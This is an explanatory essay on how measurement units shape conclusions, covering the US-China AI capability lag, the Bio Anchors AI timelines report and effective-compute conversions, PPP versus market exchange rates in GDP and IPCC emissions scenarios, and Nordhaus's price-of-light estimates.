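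When progress speeds up, a gap that stays the same in points shrinks in months, and a lag that stays the same in months grows in points. For example, a country that stays six months behind trails by 3 points when progress is 6 points a year and by 7 points when it is 14. An analyst measuring in points could correctly report that the gap had more than doubled, while one measuring in months could correctly report no change.

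The same conversion turns a company's gains into time. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* applies it to Claude Mythos Preview and argues that Anthropic made at least half a year of normal progress in two months. "Normal" means the earlier trend, so a faster baseline trend would give a smaller figure. Similarly, dprkay found gaps of 1.6 to 1.7 points between pairs of Anthropic models and converted them to three weeks at 29 points a year. At 14 points a year, the same gaps would be six weeks.

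### How far behind China is

The table applies the formula to five Chinese models, using Epoch AI's scores. The last column shows, without using the formula, how many months earlier an American company had first released a model that scored at least as high.

| Chinese model | Released | Gap to best US model | Months behind at 14 points a year | Months since a US model scored as high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
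| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 6.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 6.9 | 5.9 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 8.2 | 7.0 | 5.2 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 5.2 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

China fell further behind in points during 2025 and early 2026, then regained some of the lost points. The two estimates of the lag in months agree well for Kimi K3 but not for Kimi K2 Thinking. American companies had gained only about 3 points in the half-year before Kimi K2 Thinking came out, so its 4.2-point lag was longer in months than the average pace suggests.

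A lag measured on the day the trailing country releases a new best model is the smallest it will be for a while. On 15 July 2026 the best Chinese model was Qwen3.7-Max, 8.9 points, or 7.7 months, behind Claude Fable 5. Kimi K3 cut the lag by more than three months the next day. The timing of the July measurement may partly explain why Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency in November, put the American lead at six to nine months, longer than the index showed after Kimi K3's release. Another possible reason is that GPT-6 Astra had since raised the best American score to 166. If Kimi K3 had still been the best Chinese model in November, the lag would have been a little over seven months, but Moonshot AI had already released Kimi K3.1 Pro.

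All these estimates have wide error ranges. Epoch AI's 90% interval is 154.7 to 159.7 for Kimi K3 and 159.3 to 165.8 for Claude Fable 5. If the two errors are independent, the gap could be from about 1 to 9 points, or roughly one to eight months. The errors probably aren't independent, since both models were given many of the same tests. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) introduced a method for Epoch AI that compares two models directly, which suits this question better than two separate intervals.

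Percentage scores are harder to turn into months. On 6 October 2026 Vals AI's *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks* listed Google's Gemini 4 Argon first with 68.9% and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Pro as the best Chinese model with 55.2%. The Chinese model was 13.7 percentage points behind, scored four-fifths as much as the leader and failed 1.4 times as often. Under the formula that Ho and colleagues used, the gap is about 12 months if the benchmark's slope is 1 and about 6 if it is 2. The slope depends on how widely the test's tasks vary in difficulty, so 13.7 points on another test could mean a very different lag. The lag also depends on where the two scores fall, since a rise from 85% to 98.7% requires more than four times the gain in capability of a rise from 50% to 63.7%.

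The choice of tests can also change which model leads. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the full index and set a record of 170 on the index's mathematics version, but Claude Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on the software version. On Vals AI's list, Xiaomi's model was ahead of Grok 4.7, so a Chinese company can trail the best American company by months and still lead another American company.

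A lag of several months doesn't mean that China will catch up in several months. From DeepSeek-R1 to Kimi K3, the best Chinese score rose about 12 points a year while the leading models' score rose about 14, and at those rates the gap would keep growing. From Kimi K2 Thinking to Kimi K3, the best Chinese score rose about 16 points a year. If that rate held and the leaders stayed at 14, China would close the 5.2-point gap in a little over two years. American developers have roughly seven to nine times China's computing power and may well speed up again before then.

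## Forecasting AI timelines from operations: the biological anchors report

A gap in test scores can show how far one developer trails another, but not when AI will match people at most kinds of work. Forecasters have often tried to estimate that date by comparing computers with the brain. In 1998 the roboticist Hans Moravec made the comparison in instructions per second, estimating that a computer needs about a billion to do what the retina does and that the brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. That gives 10¹⁴ instructions per second, which Moravec expected cheap machines to reach in the 2020s. In 2005 the inventor Ray Kurzweil used a figure of 10¹⁶ calculations per second for the brain and expected $1,000 to buy that much computing by around 2020.

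Moravec's hardware forecast was more accurate than Kurzweil's. At its 2025 price, an H100 provides about 8 × 10¹³ 8-bit operations per second per $1,000, which is slightly below Moravec's figure and about 1/130 of Kurzweil's.

But speed per dollar leaves out the computation needed for training. A brain that runs at 10¹⁴ operations per second performs about 10²³ operations in its first 30 years. OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train in 2020, and it couldn't do most of what a 30-year-old can.

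### Six guesses at the operations needed

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy and now at METR, counted training operations instead. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra (2020) warned that many of the numbers were still in flux and asked people not to share the main graphs on social media. The report, usually called "Bio Anchors", runs to more than 200 pages with its appendices. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* goes through it step by step.

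Cotra asked when a developer might be able to afford to train a "transformative" model, one whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. To answer this, Cotra estimated how many operations the training would take with the algorithms of 2020 and when someone could pay for them.

Nobody knew the number of operations, so Cotra made six guesses from biology, called anchors, and gave each a weight. The lifetime anchor is the computation a human brain performs from birth to age 32. Cotra raised the raw figure because human designs are usually less efficient than nature's and because, if it were right, models of the time would already have been close to transformative. The evolution anchor is all the computation that animals' nervous systems have performed since the first neurons. Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time and that the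 average one computed as much as a nematode, a tiny worm.

The other four anchors start from a model that does as much computation as a brain for each "subjective second", the time in which it processes as much data as a person does in one second. For text, that is three or four words. Roughly,

operations = operations per subjective second × number of training examples × length of each example in subjective seconds.

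The number of examples depends on the size of the model. For three of the anchors, Cotra assumed that a transformative model has about as many weights as neural networks with that much computation typically have. For the genome anchor, Cotra assumed that it has as many weights as there are bytes in human DNA. The length of an example, which Cotra called the effective horizon, is how much the model must process before its trainers can tell whether a change improved it. The horizon ranges from 1 to 1,000 subjective seconds for the short-horizon anchor, up to 12 days for the medium one and up to 32 years for the long one. Cotra considered the horizon the largest source of uncertainty.

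| Anchor | Median operations with 2020 algorithms | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The highest anchor is ten trillion times the lowest. Cotra kept the remaining 10% of the weight for the possibility that every anchor is far too low.

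### From operations to a year

The second part needed three forecasts. Cotra expected the price of computation to halve every 2.5 years until it had fallen a millionfold. She expected spending on the largest training run to double every two years after 2025 until it reached 1% of the GDP of the richest country. Every two to three years, better algorithms would halve the operations needed, up to a limit that differed between anchors.

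The combined estimate was an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. Cotra also gave a conservative median of 2090 and an aggressive one of 2040, according to *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*.

Two years later, *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) moved the median for transformative AI to about 2040 and raised its probability by 2036 from 15% to 35%. The main reason was that Cotra now thought a model that automated most AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems could soon automate the rest. Cotra had previously imagined a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does. The less capable model might also need only short training examples.

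Another change corrected a conversion error. Cotra had assumed that a dollar bought 10¹⁷ operations in 2020, but the true figure was nearly ten times higher. At the report's rates, falling prices, rising spending and better algorithms together multiply the effective computation available to a developer by about 2.5 a year, so an error of that size delays the forecast date by about two and a half years.

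### "Operations with 2020 algorithms" as a unit

Cotra's threshold counts operations as a developer would have used them in 2020. A run in a later year therefore needs converting:

operations with 2020 algorithms = actual operations × gain from better algorithms since 2020.

The report's unit is effective compute with 2020 as the base year, and algorithmic progress is the conversion factor. Halving the operations needed every 2.5 years means a gain of 1.32 times a year. Ho and colleagues estimated in December 2025 that the gain is about sixfold a year, compared with about threefold in a 2024 estimate also led by Ho.

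The next table converts the 5 × 10²⁶ operations used to train Grok 4 in 2025 at each rate, then shows when the largest run would reach 3 × 10³⁴, the medium-horizon anchor. The cumulative weight, counted from the lowest anchor, passes 50% there. The third column uses Cotra's assumption that actual operations grow by a factor of 1.9 a year through cheaper chips and higher spending. The last column uses the fivefold yearly growth that Epoch AI measures.

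| Yearly gain from algorithms | Grok 4 in 2020-algorithm operations | Date at 1.9× compute a year | Date at 5× compute a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.32× (Cotra) | 2 × 10²⁷ | 2043 | 2034 |
| 3× (2024 estimate) | 1.2 × 10²⁹ | 2032 | 2030 |
| 6× (Ho and colleagues) | 3.9 × 10³⁰ | 2029 | 2028 |

Changing only the algorithmic rate, from Cotra's to sixfold, brings the date forward by about 15 years, or by only about 6 if compute grows as fast as it actually has. The date of 2043 is earlier than Cotra's median partly because this calculation ignores the ceilings and treats each anchor as a single number.

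The conversion factor also affects how much the choice of anchor matters. At Cotra's rates, the largest training run would take about 33 years to grow from the lifetime anchor to the evolution anchor. With a sixfold gain from algorithms, it would take about 12.

The choice of rate also determines whether the evidence has already ruled out an anchor. At Cotra's rate, Grok 4 was a factor of five below the lifetime anchor in 2025, so that anchor could still have been right. At a threefold rate, Grok 4 was a factor of twelve above it, yet no AI had transformed the world the way the Industrial Revolution did, which would rule the anchor out.

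### What went right and wrong

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published in February 2026, judges that Cotra got most of the hard parts right. Deep learning kept improving with scale, and spending and chip prices moved about as the report forecast. The report's conclusion was still some twenty years too late by the standards of the 2026 debate. The article relies on a 2025 report card by John Crox, who compared forecasts with data from Epoch AI. Cotra and Tom Davidson, who published an updated version of the model in 2023, expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Algorithms improved threefold a year instead of the expected 1.3-fold, which accounts for about three-quarters of the gap on a logarithmic scale. Neither forecaster accounted for training runs getting longer.

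Cotra's algorithmic forecast rested mainly on one study, which found that the operations needed to match a 2012 image classifier fell 44-fold in seven years, halving every 16 months. Cotra lengthened the halving time to two to three years, reasoning that researchers improve faster on a narrow test they can optimize directly than on a broad ability that nobody can yet measure. Keeping it at 16 months would have moved the table's 2043 date to 2038. Astral Codex Ten cites later research in which algorithms improved about ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones. Matching an old image classifier had become an easy task, so Cotra should have shortened the halving time instead of lengthening it.

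Cotra had said that this part of the model got the least attention. The blogger nostalgebraist noticed the remark at the time and warned readers not to trust the forecast much. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, argued that the model was too confident because it used single values for the rate of algorithmic progress and the price trend. A range of algorithmic rates would have shown how much the forecast depended on the rate chosen. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely.

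Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model and got a median of 2030, compared with Davidson's published median of 2043. The retrospective treats Bio Anchors as encouraging for forecasting in general because the model worked once someone corrected its inputs. That may be too generous, since Crox corrected them after seeing the data.

### Whether operations were the right unit

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), rejected the whole approach in 2021, arguing that the brain's computation has no known connection to how researchers will build AI and that some new method would probably make the calculation irrelevant before the 2050s. His doubts about such a late date have held up well, but Astral Codex Ten answers that no new method has overturned the calculation, and that progress came from more compute and better algorithms, as Cotra had assumed.

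*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply posted the same month, disagrees, arguing that reasoning models, which use more computation when they answer, are the kind of change Yudkowsky meant. By the estimates it cites, GPT-5 took about 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train, only two and a half times as many as GPT-4, while earlier generations had each taken about 100 times as many as the one before. A commenter replied that reasoning gave a gain worth about two years, nearly for free, but that developers can't keep repeating it because longer reasoning soon costs more than hiring people. Scores on Epoch AI's index are some evidence against the commenter, because reasoning models have also kept improving faster than other models since their initial jump. A count of training operations doesn't capture this faster improvement, or the abilities of the 2026 Claude models that took fewer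 than 10²⁶ operations to train.

The same reply objects to averaging the anchors. Averaging cancels random errors when several methods measure the same thing, but Cotra's anchors are rival theories, so averaging them helps only if one of them is about right. Nematodes account for more than 90% of the computation in the evolution anchor, which is a reason to doubt that the figure is relevant to human intelligence. Roodman's *Thoughts on Biological Anchors* had also criticized how the report combines its anchors. The defense is that the high and low anchors roughly cancel out, and that keeping only the most plausible one, a human brain with a horizon of hours to days, hardly changes the result. This means that including the other anchors does little harm, but the remaining one could still be wrong.

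Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the *AI 2027* scenario, praised the report's framework but replaced its biological anchors with separate estimates of the operations needed.

Other critics thought that data would run out before compute. In the discussion of Cotra's update, one reader compared the 22 trillion data points that a median transformative model would need with an estimate of 3.2 trillion tokens of public text. A defender of the report wrote that a forecaster who expects a data shortage can account for it within the framework by raising the number of operations required and slowing its decline. The arithmetic works, but the result is then a forecast about data, even though its unit is operations.

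Whether DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla result moves the forecast date later or earlier depends on what the threshold stands for. Researchers had believed that the best amount of training text grows with the 0.8 power of a model's size, and Chinchilla showed that it grows in direct proportion. Cotra had fixed the size of the model by analogy with the brain, so the result meant that training would need more text and more operations, which moved the date later. Several readers objected that reaching any given level of ability with fewer operations should bring the date closer. Both inferences are valid, but the first assumes that a transformative model has to be a certain size, and the second that it has to reach a certain ability. The second assumption seems more natural, since nobody needs a model of a particular size.

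### Why effective compute has no single conversion factor

The sixfold estimate is much less certain than the table suggests. Ho and colleagues first measured how much capability rises with compute when the training recipe stays the same, using three families of Meta's Llama models. They then attributed the industry's remaining improvement to better algorithms. Capability rose by 0.168 units for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute, and algorithms added 0.297 units a year. A year of better algorithms therefore raised capability as much as multiplying compute by e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six. That factor is 5 when estimated from the original Llama, 4 from Llama 2 and 20 from Llama 3.1, and the full range runs from 1 to 50.

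With Cotra's growth in compute, a factor of 1 puts the crossing date in 2054, slightly later than Cotra's 2020 median. A factor of 50 puts it before 2025, and Grok 4 would already have passed the threshold.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a slightly different rate. It finds that after one model reaches a given level of ability, the fewest operations any later model needs to reach that level fall by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. Readers of the LessWrong version objected that a few inefficient models, such as Grok 3, might drive the result, and the author replied that the fall was also steep at levels without such models. Even if the estimate is right, it describes how quickly later models can match an existing ability with fewer operations, while a forecast of transformative AI needs the rate for the first model to reach a new level.

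A deeper problem is that some algorithms help more at large scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines the gain from a new algorithm as a function of compute. If the new algorithm needs only C ÷ f(C) operations to match what the old one achieves with C, the gain at that scale is f(C). One conversion factor is enough only if f is the same at every scale.

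They tested this by training small models with and without each innovation. Most changes gave less than a twofold gain that hardly varied with scale, and together these changes gave less than a tenfold gain. But the advantage of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, over its predecessor, the LSTM, grew with compute. The Transformer needed 7.9 times fewer operations to reach a low level of performance and 29 times fewer to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to the compute of 2023 gives a 352-fold gain from switching from LSTMs to early Transformers. This estimate may be too high or too low, because their largest models had under 30 million weights and the result is sensitive to small errors in the measured trend.

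The choice of baseline then determines the measured rate of progress. Suppose developers train Transformers with a "mixture of experts" design, which activates only part of the model for each token, and use more compute each year. Compared with LSTMs, the efficiency of these models grows by 63% a year. Compared with ordinary Transformers, the efficiency of the same models stays twice as high, so it does not grow. Economists call a version of this difficulty the index number problem.

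Cotra's report uses 2020 algorithms as its starting point, which is further in the past every year. A forecaster who assumes that algorithms improve sixfold a year until 2029 is assuming a total gain of about ten millionfold since 2020. Nobody can test this directly, because it would require training a model with 2020 algorithms on about 10³⁴ operations.

*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) uses invented numbers to show how two reasonable tests of one year's progress can differ. In its example, a company trains its best model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and, using better algorithms, with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026.

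| | Test at 2026 scale | Test at 2025 scale |
|---|---|---|
| Operations the 2026 algorithms use | 3 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| Operations the 2025 algorithms need to match them | 10²⁶ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Gain | 3.3× | 2.5× |

The right test depends on the question. Davidson wants to know whether AI that improves its own algorithms could set off explosive progress while the number of chips stays about the same, so the test at 2025 scale suits that question. Davidson thinks the difference between the tests is small, since companies probably measure their progress every few months, which gives a new algorithm little time to benefit from extra compute between measurements. The difference would be much larger for an algorithm measured years after its discovery. In another of Davidson's invented examples, a method gives a 1.1-fold gain at 10²⁰ operations and a fourfold gain at 10²⁵.

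The evidence on how much compute researchers need to find better algorithms is mixed. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and found that researchers could have developed about half of them with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2. Nine needed almost none, mostly because they do the same arithmetic faster, which saves time on the chip without changing the operation count. But Epoch AI's *How Fast Can Algorithms Advance Capabilities?* reports a review by University of Chicago researchers, who found that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. Part of the disagreement is about units, because Barnett counts every innovation equally, while Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72% of the measured progress, on a logarithmic scale, to the Transformer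 alone. However, the Transformer itself took little compute to develop, with Barnett putting its experiments at 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on eight chips.

If the gain from algorithms grows with scale, a forecaster who changes the growth rate of compute must also change the rate of algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues calculate a gain of 63% a year when training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, so the gain rises with roughly the 0.35 power of compute. At that exponent, the part of algorithmic progress that comes from scale alone would be 1.8-fold a year if compute grew fivefold a year, but only 1.2-fold if it grew 1.9-fold. The sixfold estimate comes from years when compute grew fast, and it would probably be lower if growth slowed to Cotra's rate. The shift of about 15 years in Cotra's date is therefore likely too large, and the shift of about 6 years is a better guide.

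## Economic overtaking, climate scenarios and the price of light

Economists argued about units long before anyone counted the operations used to train AI models. Three of their disputes have figures good enough to calculate how much the unit mattered: the size of China's economy, the emissions scenarios the UN's climate panel published in 2000, and the price of light since 1800.

### When China's economy passes America's

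At market exchange rates, China's economy has not yet overtaken that of the United States. Visual Capitalist's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026) lists October forecasts by the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which put 2026 output at $32.64 trillion for the United States and $21.55 trillion for China. On those figures, the American economy is 51% larger.

China's economy is larger than America's at purchasing power parity (PPP), which allows for lower prices in China. *Europe, the US, and China* (Frankel, 2026) dates the overtaking to 2017, and the IMF's PPP estimates for 2025 put China about a third ahead. An American lead of 1.51 to 1 at market exchange rates reverses if Chinese prices are less than 66% of American ones. The two IMF comparisons imply that Chinese prices are about half of American ones, so changing the unit reverses the ranking.

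In 2014 the IMF's figures showed China's GDP at PPP passing that of the United States that year. The World Bank's price survey for 2017 later lowered the estimate of China's GDP by 16%, which helps explain why Frankel gives the later date.

Forecasts at market exchange rates have slipped much further. The London consultancy Cebr forecast in December 2020 that China would overtake the United States in 2028. A year later it said 2030, and a year after that 2036. Its December 2025 table runs to 2040, and Visual Capitalist's *The World Economy in 2040, in One Chart* (2026) reports that China only narrows the American lead by then, so the forecast date has moved back by more than twelve years since 2020.

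These dates are fragile because an economy's size in dollars depends on its prices and exchange rate as well as its output. America's GDP in dollars is 1.51 times China's. If China's grows 2 percentage points a year faster, it will catch up in about 21 years, in 2047. If it grows 1 point faster, catching up will take about 42 years. If the yuan rose 20% against the dollar, the 2-point forecast date would be nine years earlier, even if China produced nothing more. A weaker yuan or falling prices in China would push the date back in the same way.

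BRICS+ Thinking projects that China will overtake the United States by 2050 with a GDP of $46.9 trillion, according to Anadolu Agency's *World's largest economies*. The infographic doesn't specify its unit, but it must be market exchange rates, since China already leads at purchasing power parity. China would lead at that size only if the American economy grew by less than 1.5% a year from its 2026 level, which would be slow for the United States even if that rate excluded inflation.

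### Which unit measures economic power

In September 2026 the economist Paul Krugman argued that PPP is the right unit for comparing the economic power of countries, mainly because market exchange rates are unstable. The Harvard economist Frankel replied that PPP estimates are unstable too. The World Bank's program surveys prices only every three to six years, and between surveys it extrapolates from governments' growth statistics. The 2005 survey cut China's estimated GDP by 40%, the 2011 survey raised it by 21%, and the 2021 survey raised it by 5%. The Bank also revises the results of old surveys. It lowered its 2005 rate from 3.45 to 2.86 yuan per dollar, which raised its estimate of China's 2005 GDP by about 20%.

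Frankel is right that these revisions are larger than the usual yearly swings in exchange rates, but they don't threaten the current PPP ranking. China would still be about 12% ahead after another cut to its estimated GDP as large as the one in 2017, and it would take a cut of a quarter to put the United States back in front.

The stability argument doesn't settle much, because an analyst who wants a smoother series could average the market exchange rate over several years. The stronger argument is about what the money is for. Frankel's example is a contest between China and the United States to put a naval base on a South Pacific island. The island's government will compare the dollar and yuan offers at the current exchange rate, and local prices in China, such as the price of a haircut in Chengdu, don't affect that comparison. The same applies to sanctions, trade negotiations and chips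 that a country has to import.

PPP is the right unit for living standards, as Frankel fully accepts. It also suits questions about how much a country can produce from its own labor and materials. Military budgets fall between the uses suited to PPP and those suited to market rates, since armies pay soldiers at home and may buy equipment abroad. Krugman also applies PPP to Europe, and finds that European productivity has held up against America's much better than it appears to at market rates. PPP suits that comparison better than the comparison of geopolitical power, because productivity is closer to living standards.

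### The dispute over the climate scenarios

In 2000 the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) published 40 scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100. Six modeling teams produced the scenarios, which fall into four families. Two of these, A1 and B1, assume that poor regions will close most of the income gap with rich ones.

In *The IPCC Emission Scenarios* (2003), Castles, a former head of Australia's statistics office, and Henderson, a former chief economist of the OECD, called the scenarios technically unsound because they compared national incomes at market exchange rates. Market rates make poor countries look poorer than they are, so a scenario that closes most of the income gap must assume too much growth in those countries. Castles and Henderson found improbably high growth even in the scenarios with the lowest emissions, and concluded that the 40 scenarios did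 not cover the full range of possible futures.

The gap depends heavily on the unit. *IPCC SRES Revisited*, a reply by scenario authors Nakicenovic, Grübler and colleagues, puts OECD income per person in 1990 at 38.2 times that of developing Asia at market rates and 8.6 times at PPP. In the A1 scenarios, Asian income per person grows 143.8-fold by 2100 at market rates and 37.8-fold at PPP.

Nakicenovic and colleagues argued that both the market-rate and PPP figures were correct, and that Castles and Henderson had ignored the PPP figures, which one of the six models had produced and the IPCC had published. They preferred market rates for modeling because countries trade oil and grain at those rates, and because almost all earlier scenarios had used them. They also pointed out that the fastest-growing region in the PPP scenarios grows 3.5% a year for a century, while Japan's economy grew 3.8%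 a year from 1870 to 1985. This comparison is weaker than it looks because, as they noted, Japan was one unusually successful country and the scenarios describe whole regions. They stressed that the scenarios explore what could happen, without claiming that any one of them is likely.

### Why emissions moved less than incomes

Castles and Henderson continued the argument in *Economics, emissions scenarios and the work of the IPCC*, reasoning that output causes emissions, so a scenario with too much output must also have too much carbon. Holtsmark and Alfsen (2004), in *PPP-correction of the IPCC emission scenarios*, showed that this doesn't follow, because poor regions emit more carbon per dollar of output and the scenarios assume that this gap with rich regions will also close.

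Switching from market exchange rates to PPP shrinks the income gap and the carbon-intensity gap by about the same factor. By Holtsmark and Alfsen's figures, people in the OECD had 20.7 times the income of people elsewhere in 1990 at market rates, and 8.1 times at PPP. Countries outside the OECD emitted 4.1 times as much carbon per dollar as OECD countries at market rates, and 1.6 times at PPP. Dividing the income gap by the carbon gap shows that the average person in the OECD emitted about 5 times as much carbon as the average person elsewhere. The result is the same in both units because emissions per person are measured in tons, not dollars.

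The algebra for 2100 is short. Suppose a scenario fixes the poor regions' output at *a* times the rich regions' output, and their carbon per dollar at *b* times that of the rich regions. Then

poor regions' emissions = *a* × *b* × rich regions' emissions.

The exchange rate cancels out, so the calculated emissions are the same whether the modelers apply the two ratios to dollars at market rates or at PPP. In one of the B1 scenarios, *a* is about 3, *b* is about 1.25 and the OECD emits 1.1 billion tons of carbon, so the rest of the world emits about 4.1 billion. The next table gives the result for 2100, with all dollars at 1990 prices and at PPP.

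| B1 scenario in 2100 | Ratios applied at market rates | Ratios applied at PPP |
|---|---|---|
| Income per person, OECD | $79,800 | $79,800 |
| Income per person, rest of the world | $104,400 | $40,900 |
| Yearly growth of that income since 1990 | 3.4% | 2.6% |
| Carbon per dollar, rest of the world | 6.5 grams | 16.7 grams |
| World emissions (billion tons of carbon) | 5.2 | 5.2 |

Market rates make people outside the OECD 2.55 times as rich in 2100, and each dollar of their output about 2.55 times as clean. They also leave poor regions richer than rich ones, which Holtsmark and Alfsen think nobody intended. Holtsmark and Alfsen conclude that the IPCC's modelers made two mistakes that canceled out. They assume that relative prices stay as they were in 1990, but prices usually rise as a country gets richer, so the error in income is probably smaller than they estimate.

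The cancellation is exact only if a scenario sets both ratios as targets. *Market Exchange Rates Or Purchasing Power Parity* (Manne, Richels and Edmonds, 2005) used a full economic model and found the difference was "only minor". According to *Calculations for Rising Global Temperature Vary Significantly* (2005), a summary from the laboratory where Edmonds worked, switching to PPP lowered emissions in 2100 by 7% to 15% and the temperature estimate by 5.0% to 5.6%. If the model projected 3 degrees of warming, the estimate would fall by roughly 0.16 degrees. Temperature changes less than emissions because it depends on all the carbon accumulated over the century, each extra ton in the air adds a little less warming than the last, and the oceans warm slowly.

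McKibbin, Pearce and Stegman (2004), in *Can the IPCC SRES Be Improved?*, found a larger effect. In their model, a country's productivity grows faster the further it starts behind, so they ran it with starting gaps measured at PPP and again at market rates. Switching to market rates lowered China's starting level from a fifth of the American one to a tenth, and that of other developing countries from 0.4 to 0.13. Emissions were then 21% higher in 2050 and 40% higher in 2100 than with PPP. Measured in the other direction, as in the result of Manne and colleagues, PPP lowered 2100 emissions by 29%. Some of the extra carbon came from rich countries, which sold more goods to the faster-growing poor ones and earned more on their investments there.

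These tests differ mostly over whether carbon per dollar also converges. In McKibbin and colleagues' model, apparently, no target for cleaner production offsets the extra growth. They cautioned that their result doesn't carry over directly to the IPCC's scenarios, since it isn't clear that the IPCC's teams used that kind of growth model. *Exchange rates and climate change* falls between the two positions, finding that converging energy use per dollar offsets at least part of the income effect. Nakicenovic and colleagues went further, arguing that slower growth could raise emissions because poor countries would replace old power plants and factories more slowly.

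Even the largest of these effects is small compared with the other uncertainties. Total emissions over the century range from 800 billion to over 2,500 billion tons of carbon across the IPCC's scenarios. When Manne and colleagues changed their assumption about economic growth, emissions in 2100 changed by 35% and temperature by 10%, about twice as much as when they changed the exchange rate. The unit therefore greatly exaggerated the incomes of poor countries in 2100 but, on most of the evidence, barely changed the forecast of warming. It would still badly mislead an analyst asking whether those countries could afford sea walls. Quiggin (2006), in *The Stern Review on MER/PPP*, adds that the warming forecast is only this insensitive to the unit if modelers use the same exchange rates throughout. If a scenario took its income gap from one unit and its carbon per dollar from the other, the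 two effects would no longer offset each other.

### What light costs

In the mid-1990s the economist William Nordhaus burned 9 kilograms of wood and recorded the firelight with a light meter. Then he filled a Roman lamp with sesame oil and measured that too. As the BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters* explains, Nordhaus wanted to follow the price of one thing that people have always wanted, whatever device they used to get it. The unit for this is the lumen-hour. A lumen measures how much light a source gives off, and a candle gives about 13. The price of light is then

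price per lumen-hour = price of a unit of energy ÷ lumen-hours from that unit of energy.

A price index that follows candles, kerosene and electricity tracks the price of energy but misses the large increase in how much light each unit of energy gives. Bresnahan and Gordon (1996), in *Introduction to "The Economics of New Goods"*, report that a compact fluorescent lamp gives 30,000 times as much light per unit of energy as an open fire. Nordhaus estimates that light in 1992 cost a three-hundredth of what it had cost in 1800, without adjusting for inflation. Relative to an index of energy prices, the price of light fell by 3.6% a year, which compounds to a factor of about 900 over 192 years. The energy index must therefore have risen roughly threefold while the price of light fell 300-fold.

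The next table uses the BBC's figures to restate the history in hours of work. It shows how long a modern bulb would have to shine to produce the light that 60 hours of work would buy at each date.

| Source of light | Modern bulb's light for 60 hours' work |
|---|---|
| Wood fire | 54 minutes |
| Tallow candles | about 10 hours |
| Carbon-filament bulb, 1900 | 10 days |
| Tungsten bulb, 1920 | over 5 months |
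| Electric light, 1990 | 10 years |
| Compact fluorescent bulb, early 1990s | 52 years |

An hour's work buys about 500,000 times as much light from a fluorescent bulb as it did from a fire. Better lamps account for a factor of 30,000, and the remaining factor of 17 comes from an hour's work buying more energy.

British records support the general picture. *Seven centuries of energy services* (2006) found that lighting in the United Kingdom in 2000 cost less than a three-thousandth of what it had cost in 1800, and the average person used 6,500 times as much.

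Official statistics miss such falls partly because of how statisticians bring new products into an index. When the American consumer price index replaced one product with another, Bresnahan and Gordon explain, statisticians priced both in the same month and treated the whole difference as a difference in quality. Suppose an evening's light costs 10 cents from a kerosene lamp and 4 cents from an electric bulb. A household that switches saves 60%, but the index stays flat in the month of the switch and afterward follows only the price of electricity or bulbs. New products also entered late. Cars came into the index in 1935 and videocassette recorders in 1987, about a decade after they began selling in volume. (A price per token has a similar weakness, since the number of tokens in a finished task can change.)

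### From light to everything else

Nordhaus then asked how the history of wages would change if other prices had the same bias. In official data, American real wages rose 13-fold from 1800 to 1992. Nordhaus sorted goods into three groups by how much technology had changed them, from food eaten at home (least) to transport and medical care (most), and made a low and a high guess of the yearly bias for each group. The low guesses gave a 40-fold rise in wages and the high guesses a 190-fold rise. These results require an overall bias of only about 0.6 percentage points a year for the low guesses and 1.4 for the high ones.

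The economist Charles Hulten tested these results by working backward. US disposable income per person was about $17,200 in 1991. Dividing by 13 gives $1,300 for 1800, a low but possible income. Dividing by 40 gives $430, and dividing by 190 gives $90, or 25 cents a day at 1991 prices, which hardly seems enough to buy food. Bresnahan and Gordon find the estimates hard to believe.

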